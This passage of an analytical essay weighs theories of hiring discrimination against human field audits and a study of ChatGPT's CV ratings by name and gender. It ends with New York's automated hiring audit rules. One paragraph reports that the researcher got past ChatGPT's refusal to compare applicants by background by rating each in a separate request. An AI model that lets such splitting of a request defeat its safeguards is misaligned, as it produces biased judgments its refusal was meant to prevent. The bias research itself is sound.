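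Braun and colleagues expect noisier assessments to lead to lower estimates and fewer callbacks. Under Phelps's formula, this holds only for strong CVs, because noise raises the estimates for weak ones. The recruiters they describe also differ from Phelps's rational employer, because they give more weight to impressions of skills the job needs more, even when those impressions are unreliable.

Lippens's favourable jobs may not be the ones where hiring mistakes cost employers the most. A bad full-time employee costs more in wages than a bad part-time one. But a bad day-shift hire needn't cost more than a bad night-shift hire, because there may be fewer supervisors around at night to notice poor work.

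**Language.** The theory predicts a gap when the job depends on language, the employer expects the groups to differ in it, and the CV leaves the applicant's level in doubt. Suppose the employer expects majority applicants to average 80 in Dutch and minority applicants 60, and expects no other differences. At a reliability of 0.5, the gap is 1 point in a job where Dutch has a weight of 0.1 and 4 points in a job where it has a weight of 0.4.

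Stating a language level on the CV should remove most of these gaps. If the statement raises the reliability to 0.9, the gaps fall to 0.2 and 0.8 points, and if the employer fully believes it, they disappear. Since Lippens's CVs all listed the same language skills, a belief about Turkish or Arab applicants' average Dutch proficiency should have mattered little, though it could still have had some effect if the reader distrusted what applicants say about their own Dutch.

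Researchers can test this explanation by changing which language the job requires. A White American name might lower the expected level of Dutch, but it should raise the expected level of English. If beliefs about language cause the bias, applicants with such names should do relatively better in jobs that require good English. Language also can't explain a penalty in full-time or daytime jobs unless those jobs require stronger language skills, so a researcher would need to compare full-time and part-time jobs with the same language requirements.

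**A higher cutoff.** Attractive jobs draw more applicants, and the employer can be choosier. Suppose ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and average 70 for the majority and 68 for the minority in every job:

| Cutoff | Majority invited | Minority invited | Callback gap (percentage points) | Discrimination ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 84.1% | 78.8% | 5.3 | 0.94 |
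| 70 | 50.0% | 42.1% | 7.9 | 0.84 |
| 80 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 4.4 | 0.73 |

The rating gap is always 2 points, but the callback ratio gets worse as the cutoff rises. The callback gap first grows and then shrinks, so two researchers could disagree about where discrimination is worst only because one reports ratios and the other percentage points. In Lippens's ratings, too, raising the cutoff from 60 to 75 reduced the gap between Dutch names and all the others from 5.7 to 2.8 percentage points but worsened the ratio from 0.92 to 0.85.

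Any rating gap would produce this effect, including one caused by dislike, so it is not evidence for statistical discrimination. It also cannot explain why the ratings themselves differ more in favourable jobs, as Lippens reported, because a cutoff is applied after the rating.

### Dislike that depends on the job

A bias concentrated in certain jobs doesn't rule out taste-based discrimination. An employer who dislikes a group equally in every role would take the same number of points off everywhere, but dislike can vary by job. An employer might accept a minority cleaner and object to a minority manager, or worry about customers' prejudices. Men on a building site might not want a female boss, and women in a clothing shop might prefer female colleagues. Such preferences would also reproduce the change of sign between male- and female-dominated jobs.

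*Task-based discrimination* (Hurst, Rubinstein and Shimizu, 2024) models the American labour market with barriers to Black workers that depend on the tasks in each job. It introduces a measure of "contact tasks", or how much people in a job interact with others. A 2021 version of the paper used changes in the racial gap in these tasks as a proxy for changes in taste-based discrimination. This makes Lippens's language result harder to interpret, because jobs that require very good Dutch often involve a lot of talking to customers and colleagues. Either beliefs about language or dislike of contact could produce a larger gap in those jobs.

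Braun and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish customers' prejudice from recruiters' difficulty in judging applicants. If customers are prejudiced, contact with them should widen the gap in all jobs that involve a lot of it, including routine ones. If recruiters find social and analytical skills hard to judge in minority applicants, customer contact should widen the gap only in jobs that need those skills. The test works less well if customers' prejudice depends on the task, for example if they mind who advises them on a mortgage but not who takes their payment.

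### Role congruity

Role congruity theory, from social psychology, predicts the gender pattern directly. Eagly and Karau (2002), in *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders*, argued that people see a mismatch between the female gender role and leadership. This leads to two forms of prejudice, in which people consider women less suitable as leaders and think less of a leader's behaviour when the leader is a woman. Koenig (2007), in *Testing and Extending Role Congruity Theory of Prejudice*, extended the theory to any group whose stereotype doesn't fit a role. It could therefore cover men in childcare, or an ethnic minority whose stereotype clashes with a well-paid job.

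*Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men?* (Manzi, 2019) reviews this theory and related ones. It distinguishes descriptive stereotypes, or beliefs about what women and men are like, from prescriptive stereotypes, or beliefs about what they should be like. People tend to describe men as assertive and independent and women as caring and sociable, and to think that male-dominated jobs need the first set of traits and female-dominated jobs the second. In the job-level formula, the descriptive stereotypes are the priors on each trait and the perceived requirements are the weights. Role congruity theory provides the opposite priors that Phelps's theory lacks, and to this extent the two theories are hard to distinguish.

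They make different predictions in other respects. People's ideas of what a job requires can depend on who usually does it, so two jobs with the same tasks could have different gaps if one has a more masculine image. Prescriptive stereotypes may also lead people to penalise a woman for being assertive even after she has proved she can do the job, and more information about her ability wouldn't help. But Manzi cites studies in which people preferred an unmistakably successful woman to an equally qualified man, apparently because they thought she must be extraordinary. In Phelps's formula, if men's and women's CVs are equally reliable, a good CV can leave the gap unchanged and better information can shrink it, but neither can put the group with the lower prior ahead.

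The theory's prediction for men has weaker support than its prediction for women. Manzi describes a meta-analysis of 136 experiments that found bias against women in male-typed jobs but no significant overall bias against men in female-typed ones. Some research even finds that men in female-dominated occupations are promoted faster. However, fewer studies examine female-typed jobs, and many of them concern education.

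### Exaggerated stereotypes

Stereotypes may also start from a real difference and enlarge it. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2019), in *Beliefs about Gender*, propose that people who think about a group focus on whatever distinguishes it from the comparison group. If men do slightly better than women at some task, people overestimate the men and underestimate the women. When the two groups are close, the believed ability of group G in field J is approximately

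believed p_G,J = p_G,J + θσ × (p_G,J − p_−G,J).

Here p_G,J is the share of questions in the field that group G actually answers correctly, and p_−G,J is the other group's share. The number θ measures the tendency to exaggerate, and σ measures how much people have the comparison between men and women in mind. If men get 60% right, women get 50% right and θσ is 0.5, people will believe the figures are 65% and 45%, so the difference grows from 10 points to 20. In general, the difference grows by a factor of 1 + 2θσ, and so does the gap in the job-level formula if θσ is the same for every skill.

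This differs from ordinary statistical discrimination, which pulls the estimate of an individual towards the group's average but leaves the average correct. In both accounts the gap changes sign where the true difference does, so they predict the same jobs will favour men and the same jobs will favour women, but they predict gaps of different sizes. To test them, a researcher would need to know the true difference among applicants, which the female share doesn't measure.

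Bordalo and colleagues tested the idea on 1,056 people at three American universities, who answered questions in fields ranging from Disney films and cooking to mathematics and cars. The participants then estimated their own scores and a partner's. With actual performance held fixed, a male advantage of 5 percentage points in a field lowered estimates of a woman's performance by 0.7 to 2.4 points and raised estimates of a man's by 0.1 to 2.3 points.

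Two of their other results complicate the prediction. People overestimated performance on hard questions, which partly offset the stereotypes because a group's weaker fields tend to be harder for it. Participants also said that women generally know more than men about verbal skills, although the men in the experiment scored 4.5 points higher. A stereotype that exaggerates a true difference can't get the direction of that difference wrong. The participants may have been thinking of a difference outside the laboratory, but explaining every such case this way would make the theory difficult to refute.

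### Where the predictions differ

All of these accounts can explain why gaps are larger in some jobs than in others, and several can explain bias against women in jobs associated with men and against men in jobs associated with women. So finding the pattern Lippens described is not enough to show that statistical discrimination caused it. The last column lists predictions that would help to distinguish between the accounts.

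| Account | Gender gap across jobs | Ethnic gap across jobs | Effect of a more informative CV | Where it parts from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate priors on each skill | Changes sign only if the true difference among applicants does | Largest where the job needs skills on which applicants really differ | Gap shrinks | Gap is no larger than the true difference justifies |
| Less reliable CVs for one group | Against the rarer gender, if employers are selective or cautious | Largest where mistakes are costly or skills are hard to judge | Gap shrinks if the CVs become equally reliable | Weak CVs from the disadvantaged group do relatively well, and lenient employers may favour it |
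| Exaggerated stereotypes | Same direction as the true difference, but larger | Same direction as the true difference, but larger | Gap shrinks | Gap is too large for the true difference, and absent where there is none |
| Role congruity | Against women in male-typed jobs and men in female-typed jobs | Largest where the group's stereotype clashes with the role | Doubts about ability shrink, but penalties for breaking norms remain | The job's image matters even when the tasks are the same |
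| Dislike that varies by job | Follows the preferences of employers, colleagues or customers | Largest in jobs with much contact or high status, if that is where the dislike is strongest | No change | Gap remains when ability is fully known |
| Higher cutoff in better jobs | Ratio worsens in selective jobs, with no change of sign | Ratio worsens in selective jobs | Depends on what caused the rating gap | Rating gap is the same in every job |

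## Do human recruiters discriminate where the theory predicts?

Human recruiters largely follow the theory's predictions for gender. Dozens of field experiments support the finding that employers tend to favour women in occupations where women are common and men where women are rare. Ethnic discrimination is larger on average, but there is little sign that it is greater in jobs with better conditions or higher language demands. Evidence from human recruiters therefore supports the gender half of the pattern that Lippens found in ChatGPT much better than the ethnic half.

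### Gender gaps follow the make-up of the occupation

Most correspondence audits are too small to show whether the gender gap differs between occupations. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, therefore combined 57 of them, mostly from Europe and North America. They went back to the data and, for each occupation in each experiment, subtracted men's callback rate from women's, which gave them 298 estimates. They then looked up the share of women in each occupation, in the relevant country and year where possible, and fitted a line that gave more weight to the more precise estimates:

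callback gap (women minus men) = −3.02 + 8.15 × female share.

The line puts women's callback rate 3 percentage points below men's in an occupation with no women and 5.1 points above men's in an occupation with only women. The gap is zero where about 37% of workers are women, so women have a slight advantage in an evenly split occupation.

The slope of 8.15 has a standard error of 1.50, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.2 to 11.1. Experiments differ in their CVs and in what they count as a callback, but comparing only occupations within the same experiment gives a similar slope of 7.5.

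The line predicts average gaps much better than gaps in single occupations. True gaps scatter around it with an estimated standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the scatter is normal, as the model assumes, women would still be ahead in about a fifth of occupations that employ no women. Some of this scatter may come from the broad occupational categories, which can lump together jobs with very different shares of women.

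The scatter and the small samples help explain why earlier studies seemed to contradict each other. Galos and Coppock could estimate a separate slope for 37 of the experiments, and only 7 were statistically significant. Women were 1.2 points ahead on average across all 57 experiments, but that figure depends on which jobs the researchers chose.

Pooling countries can mix up differences between national labour markets with differences between occupations, as Park and Oh (2025) point out in *Getting a Foot in the Door*. They limited their meta-analysis to 37 American audits from 1990 to 2022, with 243,202 applications. They found no significant gender gap overall, but the gender composition of the occupation again predicted the direction of bias.

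The bias against men in women's jobs seems stronger than the bias against women in men's jobs. The difference is about 2 points at the two ends of Galos and Coppock's line. For *Gender discrimination in hiring*, Ahmed, Granberg and Khanna (2021) sent more than 3,200 applications to Swedish employers in 15 occupations. Men were about half as likely as women to get a positive response in female-dominated occupations, and there was no significant difference in male-dominated or mixed ones.

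Discrimination against women has also declined in both male-typed and gender-balanced jobs, while discrimination against men in female-typed jobs has remained. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (2023), a meta-analysis by Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, found this pattern in 85 field audits covering 361,645 applications between 1976 and 2020. Members of the public and scientists asked to forecast the results expected a decline but overestimated how much bias was left. Because of this decline, a line fitted to several decades of experiments may exaggerate the penalty women face in male-typed jobs today.

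Real employers penalise men more than women, at least at the callback stage. This is almost the reverse of the result in the experiments that Manzi reviewed, which found a significant overall bias only against women.

The change in the direction of discrimination fits Phelps's formula if recruiters expect men to be better at some skills and women at others, but it fits role congruity theory and a dislike of men or women that varies by job equally well. Galos and Coppock treat the female share only as a marker of whatever forces produced it and don't try to identify the mechanism.

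### Average ethnic discrimination

Louis Lippens, who ran the ChatGPT study, has also led much of the recent work on human recruiters. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, combined 306 correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020, with over 900,000 applications. In the 143 experiments on race or national origin, the pooled discrimination ratio was 0.66, so minority applicants received about a third fewer positive responses than majority applicants. The ratio varied by group:

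| Applicants' origin | Discrimination ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arab, Maghrebi or Middle Eastern | 0.54 | 0.48–0.60 |
| East or South-East Asian | 0.57 | 0.42–0.76 |
| African, African American or Black | 0.64 | 0.57–0.72 |
| South Asian | 0.70 | 0.64–0.77 |
| Southern European | 0.70 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Eastern European | 0.72 | 0.53–0.99 |
| Northern or Western European | 0.82 | 0.67–1.00 |
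| Hispanic, Latin American or Caribbean | 0.87 | 0.72–1.05 |

These figures come from the working paper. The version published in 2023 reports a reduction of about 41% for Arab, Maghrebi and Middle Eastern applicants, or a ratio of 0.59. The order of the groups is somewhat uncertain because researchers tested them in different countries and for different jobs.

The same meta-analysis found no significant overall gender discrimination, and a ratio of 1.07 for women compared with men after excluding extreme results. Gender gaps favor men in some occupations and women in others, so they largely cancel out. Ethnic gaps don't cancel out in this way, so an ethnic penalty in a particular kind of job is weak evidence for the theory, which has to predict where the penalty is larger than usual.

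### Contracts, pay and language demands

*Understanding ethnic hiring discrimination* (Lippens, Dalle and colleagues, 2023) tested what increases ethnic discrimination in hiring in Belgium. Between February 2020 and May 2021, the researchers sent pairs of applications to 890 vacancies in the Antwerp and Ghent areas. One applicant in each pair had a Flemish name and the other had a Ghanaian, Moroccan, Slovak or Turkish name. All had Belgian nationality. Employers responded positively to 33.4% of applications with Flemish names and 28.1% of the others, a ratio of 0.84.

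The researchers had drawn up fourteen hypotheses about where this gap should grow or shrink, and they tested them together. Testing them one at a time can mislead because, for example, jobs with a lot of customer contact may also be in smaller firms.

Only one hypothesis concerned a favourable condition, a permanent contract. An employer can let a fixed-term contract run out, so a bad hire does less harm, and a cautious employer should discriminate less when filling fixed-term jobs. No such effect appeared in a regression comparing contract types. Minority applicants' odds of a better response were about 23% lower than Flemish applicants' for permanent jobs and 24% lower for fixed-term ones. But the estimated difference is imprecise, with a 95% interval that includes both no penalty in fixed-term jobs and a penalty twice as large as in permanent jobs.

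The experiment examined other favourable conditions less closely. The researchers used the average wage in each occupation only as a control, and none of the fourteen hypotheses was about full-time hours or day shifts, two of the conditions in which Lippens found more ethnic bias from ChatGPT. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that favourable conditions raise ethnic discrimination among human recruiters, but it does not rule this out.

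The type of employer mattered more. Minority applicants' relative odds of a positive response were 57% higher at not-for-profit organisations, including public bodies, and about 16% higher for each standard deviation increase in workforce size. The second result fits statistical discrimination fairly well, because large employers can afford better screening and, as Aigner and Cain argued, can absorb an occasional bad hire. But large employers also tend to have formal procedures, which could produce the same result by restraining prejudiced recruiters.

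There was also weak evidence that employers discriminate more when they have plenty of applicants. Applicants with Moroccan names did worse in occupations that weren't on the official Flemish list of hard-to-fill jobs. However, a higher cutoff would produce this pattern whatever caused the underlying gap. The result was also no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

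**Language.** The best test of language demands is in *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?* (2011), for which Oreopoulos sent 12,910 CVs to 3,225 job postings in Toronto and Montreal in 2008 and 2009. Employers called back 15.7% of applicants with English names and Canadian degrees and work experience, and 11.3% of those with the same background but Chinese, Indian or Pakistani names, a ratio of 0.72.

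If employers doubted these applicants' English, the callback gap should have been larger in jobs that involve more speaking and writing. Oreopoulos used O*NET, an American database of occupations, to score each job on speaking, writing and social perceptiveness, then divided the jobs into ten groups from least to most demanding. The gap averaged 5.0 points across the five less demanding groups and 4.9 points across the other five. It was largest, at 6.7 points, in the most demanding group, which included executive recruiters, and smallest, at 2.9 points, in the group just below. The lowest callback ratios, a little over 0.5, were in the middle, among jobs such as administrative assistant and electrical engineer.

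These were mostly jobs for graduates with several years of experience, so even the programmers at the bottom of the scale may have needed reasonable English. A wider range of jobs might have shown a difference. But the Belgian experiment does not support the language explanation either. The ethnic gap there was, if anything, slightly smaller in jobs with more outside contact, which presumably need better Dutch. That result was weak, and the experiment took place during a pandemic, when many people had stopped meeting customers.

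### Beliefs or dislike?

Oreopoulos emailed 300 of the employers to ask why a foreign name might lower an applicant's chances. Only 29 replied, but nearly all of them said that employers treat the name as a sign of poor language skills. Some added that recruiters get more blame for a bad hire than credit for an exceptional one.

The recruiters were describing statistical discrimination, and the experiment included a test of it. Oreopoulos randomly added a line listing languages to about a quarter of the CVs. The line claimed fluency in English and French, plus the applicant's mother tongue if the name was foreign. If a foreign name makes recruiters expect weaker English, this line should help foreign-named applicants more than English-named ones.

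| Name, degree and experience | Callback rate | Effect of listing fluency, in points (standard error) |
|---|---:|---:|
| English name, Canadian degree and experience | 15.7% | +2.0 (1.5) |
| Foreign name, Canadian degree and experience | 11.3% | +0.7 (1.4) |
| Foreign name and degree, Canadian experience | 11.0% | +5.8 (1.9) |
| Foreign name and degree, mixed experience | 8.5% | −1.0 (1.5) |
| Foreign name, degree and experience | 5.9% | +3.6 (1.6) |

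The third row gives the strongest support for statistical discrimination. Listing fluency helped these applicants by 3.8 points more than it helped English-named applicants, which would close most of the gap between them. But that difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. In the fourth row, the line about languages had no effect.

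The second row is harder for the theory to explain. These applicants had studied and worked only in Canada. If employers took that as proof of good English, doubts about English can't explain why these applicants got fewer callbacks. If employers still had doubts, a statement of fluency should have helped. A defender of the theory could reply that employers distrust what applicants say about their own English, or that mentioning Punjabi or Mandarin made these applicants seem more foreign.

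Degrees from prestigious universities, Canadian references and proof of permanent residence might reassure a recruiter, but they did not significantly help foreign-named applicants. Canadian experience helped a great deal, even when the job descriptions were the same. Recruiters may find local experience easier to judge, as the theory suggests. Yet applicants with English names and only British experience did almost as well as Canadians, which could be because recruiters trusted their English or because they liked British people.

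The result for Greek names is also hard to reconcile with the language explanation. Greek names lowered the callback rate by 4.0 points, about as much as Chinese or Indian names, although Oreopoulos expected employers to assume that a Greek-named applicant with a Canadian degree was born in Canada. He suggested that employers may favor English names rather than penalize particular minorities. Only 366 CVs had Greek names, so the size of their effect is uncertain.

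The other version of the theory, unequal reliability, might fit the evidence better. Oreopoulos thought the recruiters' replies gave it no support, because nobody mentioned that immigrants' English was more variable. But one recruiter said that with an English name "you know what you're getting into", and that it would take a phone call to find out whether an applicant of Indian origin had an accent. That sounds like a worry about uncertainty as much as about average English ability.

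Another explanation, between belief and dislike, is that recruiters, who read CVs quickly, may react to the name before reading the line about languages. Oreopoulos considered this plausible, partly because none of the recruiters who replied acknowledged that other details on the CV might settle their doubts. In Phelps's formula, such a recruiter has a low prior for language and keeps r close to zero whatever the CV says. The cause would still be a belief, but more information wouldn't shrink the gap, so the usual test would wrongly indicate dislike.

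*Is Labour Market Discrimination against Ethnic Minorities Better Explained by Taste or Statistics?* (Lippens, Baert and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 48 studies from 2000 to 2019. Taste-based discrimination had support in 20 of the 30 studies that tested for it, and statistical discrimination in 18 of 34. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the count gives small studies the same weight as large ones. Field experiments favoured taste-based discrimination more clearly.

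However, 22 of the 34 tests of statistical discrimination added information, and the reviewers note that a null result is hard to interpret unless someone checked that employers used that information. The most common test for taste-based discrimination relies on customer contact, which is hard to separate from language demands. The human evidence therefore shows where gender bias occurs much better than it explains either kind of bias.

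## What did the ChatGPT study of 34,560 ratings find?

Lippens took 1,920 job advertisements from the website of VDAB, the public employment agency of Flanders, and had ChatGPT rate 18 applicants for each. The advertisements covered 23 occupations, from administrative assistant and HR officer to IT analyst and truck driver. Most occupations had 90 advertisements, divided equally between jobs requiring no experience, at least two years and at least five. Five occupations, including clothing seller, had 60 each because there were too few advertisements at the highest level.

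He wrote a CV for each vacancy, with a suitable degree and work history, and changed only the name. The names signalled nine origins: Dutch (the language, which is also spoken in Flanders), White American, Black American, Arab, Asian, Central African, Eastern European, Hispanic and Turkish. Each vacancy had one male and one female candidate of each origin, which makes 34,560 ratings in all. A program collected the ratings in about eight hours.

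The model was the 13 June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which anyone could then use for free. It is now several generations old, and some newer models favour the groups it rated lower. When he asked ChatGPT to compare a Dutch and a Black American applicant by their backgrounds, it refused. Having it rate each applicant in a separate request bypassed this safeguard.

All the prompts were in Dutch. Three fifths of the requests used temperature zero and the rest used settings up to 1.5, but temperature made no significant difference to the ethnic gaps. Lippens took this as a hint that the bias came from the pre-training data and not from the random choice of words. But the result can't show whether the bias came from pre-training or post-training, because temperature only affects how words are picked from probabilities that both stages have shaped.

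### Average gaps between groups

ChatGPT's scores were generous, averaging 66.1 with a standard deviation of 13.3. An employer who invited everyone with at least 50 points would have invited 97% of the applicants. Applicants with Dutch names averaged 67.6 and all other applicants averaged 65.9, a rating gap of 1.70 points.

| Origin of name | Mean score | Points below Dutch names | Discrimination ratio at a cutoff of 75 |
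|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dutch | 67.62 | – | 1 |
| White American | 66.67 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Arab | 66.21 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| Central African | 66.07 | 1.55 | 0.86 |
| Hispanic | 66.01 | 1.63 | 0.83 |
| Turkish | 65.88 | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Black American | 65.80 | 1.84 | 0.84 |
| Asian | 65.47 | 2.16 | 0.81 |
| Eastern European | 65.21 | 2.42 | 0.83 |

All eight penalties are significant at the 0.1% level, but they are small. Ethnicity and temperature together explain 0.5% of the variation in scores. Adding gender, occupation and the other recorded features of the job raises this to about 17%.

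With a rating cutoff of 75, an employer would invite 18.8% of applicants with Dutch names and 16.0% of the others, an overall ratio of 0.85. With a cutoff of 60, the ratio was 0.92. The name hardly matters with a cutoff below 50, where practically everyone gets an interview, or above 79, where practically no one does.

Lippens concluded that ChatGPT generally discriminated less than human recruiters do. This is true for most groups when ChatGPT is compared with the worldwide averages, but his own field experiment in Belgium found a ratio of 0.84, almost the same as ChatGPT's at a cutoff of 75. That cutoff also gives the fairer comparison, because employers in field experiments invite only about a fifth of applicants. The order of the groups differs too, since Arab applicants fare worst with recruiters worldwide, but ChatGPT penalised Arab names less than any others except White American names.

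White Americans are the majority in their own country, yet their names scored 0.96 points lower than Dutch names. Lippens attributed this at least partly to the prompts, which were in Dutch and so fit Dutch names better. Black American names scored another 0.88 points lower. Since neither set of American names is Dutch, he attributed this second difference mainly to ethnicity. On this reading, language and ethnicity each account for about half of the gap between Black American and Dutch names.

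The split depends on White American names differing from Dutch ones only in language. But an American name also suggests foreign roots, which might lower a model's ratings whatever the language of the prompt. Repeating the experiment in English for the same Belgian jobs would help to separate the two explanations. White American names should then be rated as highly as Dutch ones if the language of the prompt caused the gap, but still lower if foreignness did.

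Women scored 0.07 points higher than men on average, with a standard error of 0.15, so there was no sign of an overall gender gap. Applicants with Turkish names were an exception, as theirs was the only one of the eight interactions between gender and ethnicity that remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

Turkish women scored 1.17 points lower than Turkish men. The paper reports this gap as 1.78 points, but that figure is the interaction effect, which also includes the 0.61 points by which Dutch women outscored Dutch men. Martiniello and Verhaeghe's respondents often misjudged the gender of Turkish names. If GPT-3.5 also misclassifies them, the gap may come from something about these particular names other than gender.

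Lippens also found that scores varied much more between names of the same group than between groups. In his example from the Central African men, Tanguy Mangala averaged 69.7 and Gaetan Bihsinga 62.6. He warned that some names might have had too few ratings to show true differences, and that may be true of these two as well.

The test statistic he reports implies about 65 ratings for each of these two names, so chance alone would typically move each average by about 1.6 points. If the group contained 30 such names, the highest and lowest averages would usually be 6 or 7 points apart even if ChatGPT treated all the names alike. The actual difference was 7.05 points, so it is weak evidence that an individual name can lower ratings by far more than the average for its group.

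### The pattern across jobs

Lippens added the comparison of gaps across different kinds of job when he revised an early draft of the paper. The claims that later researchers have repeated come from this comparison. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, for instance, cites him as finding ethnic discrimination "mainly occurring in jobs with favourable labour conditions".

The study reported ethnic bias in full-time jobs, day shifts and jobs with high language requirements. It also reported gender bias against women in male-dominated occupations, and against men in female-dominated occupations and part-time jobs. In the study's statistical interpretation, ChatGPT learned group characteristics and signals of productivity from its training text and reproduced society's stereotypes when it rated applicants.

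A penalty that switches from women to men as the job changes supports this reading, because it looks more like a belief about who suits which job than a general aversion to women. But other accounts predict the same switch, and the experiment didn't measure what the model expects of each group. The pattern itself also needs to be verified.

### Does the gender gap depend on the job?

These are the gender gaps that Lippens reported:

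| Kind of vacancy | Gap (men minus women) | Rough margin of error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Site manager | +2.2 | ±1.3 |
| Technical production manager | +0.7 | ±1.3 |
| Sales representative | +0.5 | ±1.3 |
| Legal assistant | −1.4 | ±1.3 |
| Clothing seller | −2.5 | ±1.6 |
| Any part-time job | −2.1 | ±1.6 |

The margins are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the overall spread of scores and the number of ratings. An occupation with 90 vacancies has 810 ratings for each gender, which gives a standard error of

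13.27 × √(1/810 + 1/810) = 0.66 points,

and 1.96 times this is 1.3. Clothing sellers and part-time jobs have 60 vacancies each, as may one or more of the other occupations, whose margin would then also be 1.6. The method ignores the fact that the men and women had identical CVs, but this seems to matter little here. For the overall gender gap it gives a standard error of 0.14, close to the published 0.15.

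By this measure, the gaps for sales representatives and technical production managers are too small to distinguish from zero, and the one for legal assistants is borderline. The paper's 95% interval for legal assistants is 64.39 to 67.24 for men and 66.83 to 67.50 for women. The men's interval is more than four times as wide, although both averages come from the same number of ratings. The women's interval looks too narrow, because even 810 independent ratings with the usual spread would leave a margin of 0.9 points on either side.

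Testing 23 occupations would also produce about one significant gap by chance. However, the difference between site managers and clothing sellers is hard to attribute to chance, because their gaps differ by 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 1. Choosing the two most extreme occupations after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but the p-value stays below 1% even when multiplied by 253, the number of possible pairs. ChatGPT's treatment of men and women therefore probably did depend on the job.

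It is less clear that ChatGPT's gender bias depended on how many women do the job. Lippens gives the female share as 40% for legal assistants and 48% for clothing sellers, so neither occupation is mostly female, and a man applying for either would not be seeking a gender-atypical role. These shares may be too low if the statistics combine these jobs with others. If they are accurate, they are close to the share at which human recruiters favour neither gender, which Galos and Coppock put at about 37%.

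The sample included better test cases. He did not report bias against men in administrative assistant or HR officer jobs, which women usually hold, or against women in truck driver or IT analyst jobs, which men usually hold. But he could have missed gaps of about a point in any of these jobs. A better test would fit a line through the gaps in all 23 occupations against their female shares, as Galos and Coppock did for human recruiters. This would include the occupations without a significant gap, which are just as informative about the theory.

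The part-time result may overlap with the result for clothing sellers, because shop jobs are often part-time. If many of the 60 part-time vacancies were in clothing shops, the two gaps are partly the same finding and support the theory less than two separate results would.

### Is ethnic bias concentrated in favourable jobs?

The ethnic gap was 1.75 points in full-time jobs, almost the same as the average of 1.70 for all jobs, because nearly all the jobs were full-time. The last column below shows how large the gap in each kind of vacancy would be if all the others had no ethnic gap.

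| Kind of vacancy | Number | Share of all vacancies | Ethnic gap if the rest had none |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 1,920 | 100% | 1.70 |
| Full-time | 1,860 | 96.9% | 1.75 |
| Day work | 1,823 | 94.9% | 1.79 |
| Mentions Dutch | 1,808 | 94.2% | 1.81 |

The gap in day jobs can't have been more than about a tenth of a point above the average gap, unless ChatGPT favoured minority applicants in the other jobs. Saying that bias was concentrated in full-time or daytime jobs therefore amounts to saying that it was missing from the few part-time jobs and the few with other shifts.

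For part-time jobs, the size of the gap follows from the published figures. The overall gap is a weighted average of the full-time and part-time gaps:

1.70 = (1,860/1,920) × 1.75 + (60/1,920) × part-time gap.

This gives a part-time gap of about 0.15 points, although rounding in the published means could shift it by about 0.6 points in either direction. The gap may well have been close to zero in these 60 vacancies. But the estimate is imprecise because each vacancy had only two applicants with Dutch names, which gives 120 Dutch-named ratings to compare with 960 others. The margin of error is about 2.4 points if we ignore the pairing of CVs.

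Pairing seems to make the estimates of ethnic gaps more precise, because the paper's standard errors for them are about a quarter smaller than this method would give. Reducing the margin by a quarter makes it about 1.8 points, which is still larger than the difference of about 1.6 points between the full-time and part-time gaps. If ChatGPT had rated minority applicants lower by the same amount for full-time and part-time jobs, an experiment with 60 part-time vacancies would have failed to detect the part-time gap about half the time.

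The estimate for the 97 vacancies with night work or other shift systems is only slightly more precise. Its margin of error is about 1.9 points without pairing and 1.4 with it, so the test could easily miss a gap of average size there too.

Contract type is a better test of the theory, which predicts that cautious employers discriminate more when filling permanent jobs. The sample had 1,501 permanent and 382 temporary vacancies, enough to estimate the ethnic gap in temporary jobs to within a point. In his conclusions, however, Lippens names only full-time contracts and day shifts as favourable conditions in which bias was pronounced.

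**Language requirements.** The sample supports the language result better, because the vacancies varied in which languages they required and at what level. Of the vacancies, 94% mentioned Dutch, about 41% French and 40% English, and the required level ranged from none to very good. Even so, if half the vacancies had demanded a high level and half a low one, the ethnic gaps in the two halves would have had to differ by somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9 points, a third to a half of the average gap, to stand out from chance.

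A belief that minority applicants speak poor Dutch also doesn't fit the ratings well. Every CV listed the same language skills, and someone who ignored them should have worried most about the Americans, since a Belgian with a Turkish name has probably gone to school in Belgium. Yet ChatGPT took 1.75 points off for Turkish names and only 0.96 for White American ones. A stereotype about Turkish immigrants could explain this order, but the model would have had to give more weight to the stereotype than to the CV.

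The sample also included 760 vacancies that mentioned English. Lippens made his data public, so other researchers could use it to check whether White American names do relatively well where the job requires good English.

### What a bias audit in New York would miss

New York City requires employers to publish the kind of averages that hide such differences between jobs. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two. This discrimination ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group.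 The rules don't require separate ratios for different occupations, and they allow auditors to pool data from several employers.

The *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York includes a worked example in which a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.98, which looks harmless. The same totals could come from two jobs with considerable bias in opposite directions. The split between jobs in this table is invented:

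| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Job A | 417 of 695 (60%) | 295 of 590 (50%) | 0.83 |
| Job B | 250 of 695 (36%) | 260 of 591 (44%) | 1.22 |
| Both jobs | 667 of 1,390 (48%) | 555 of 1,181 (47%) | 0.98 |

Pooling can also create a gap where there is no bias. The audits normally use records of real applicants. If more women than men apply for the jobs that are hardest to get, women's overall selection rate will be lower even if the tool treats everyone equally within each job.

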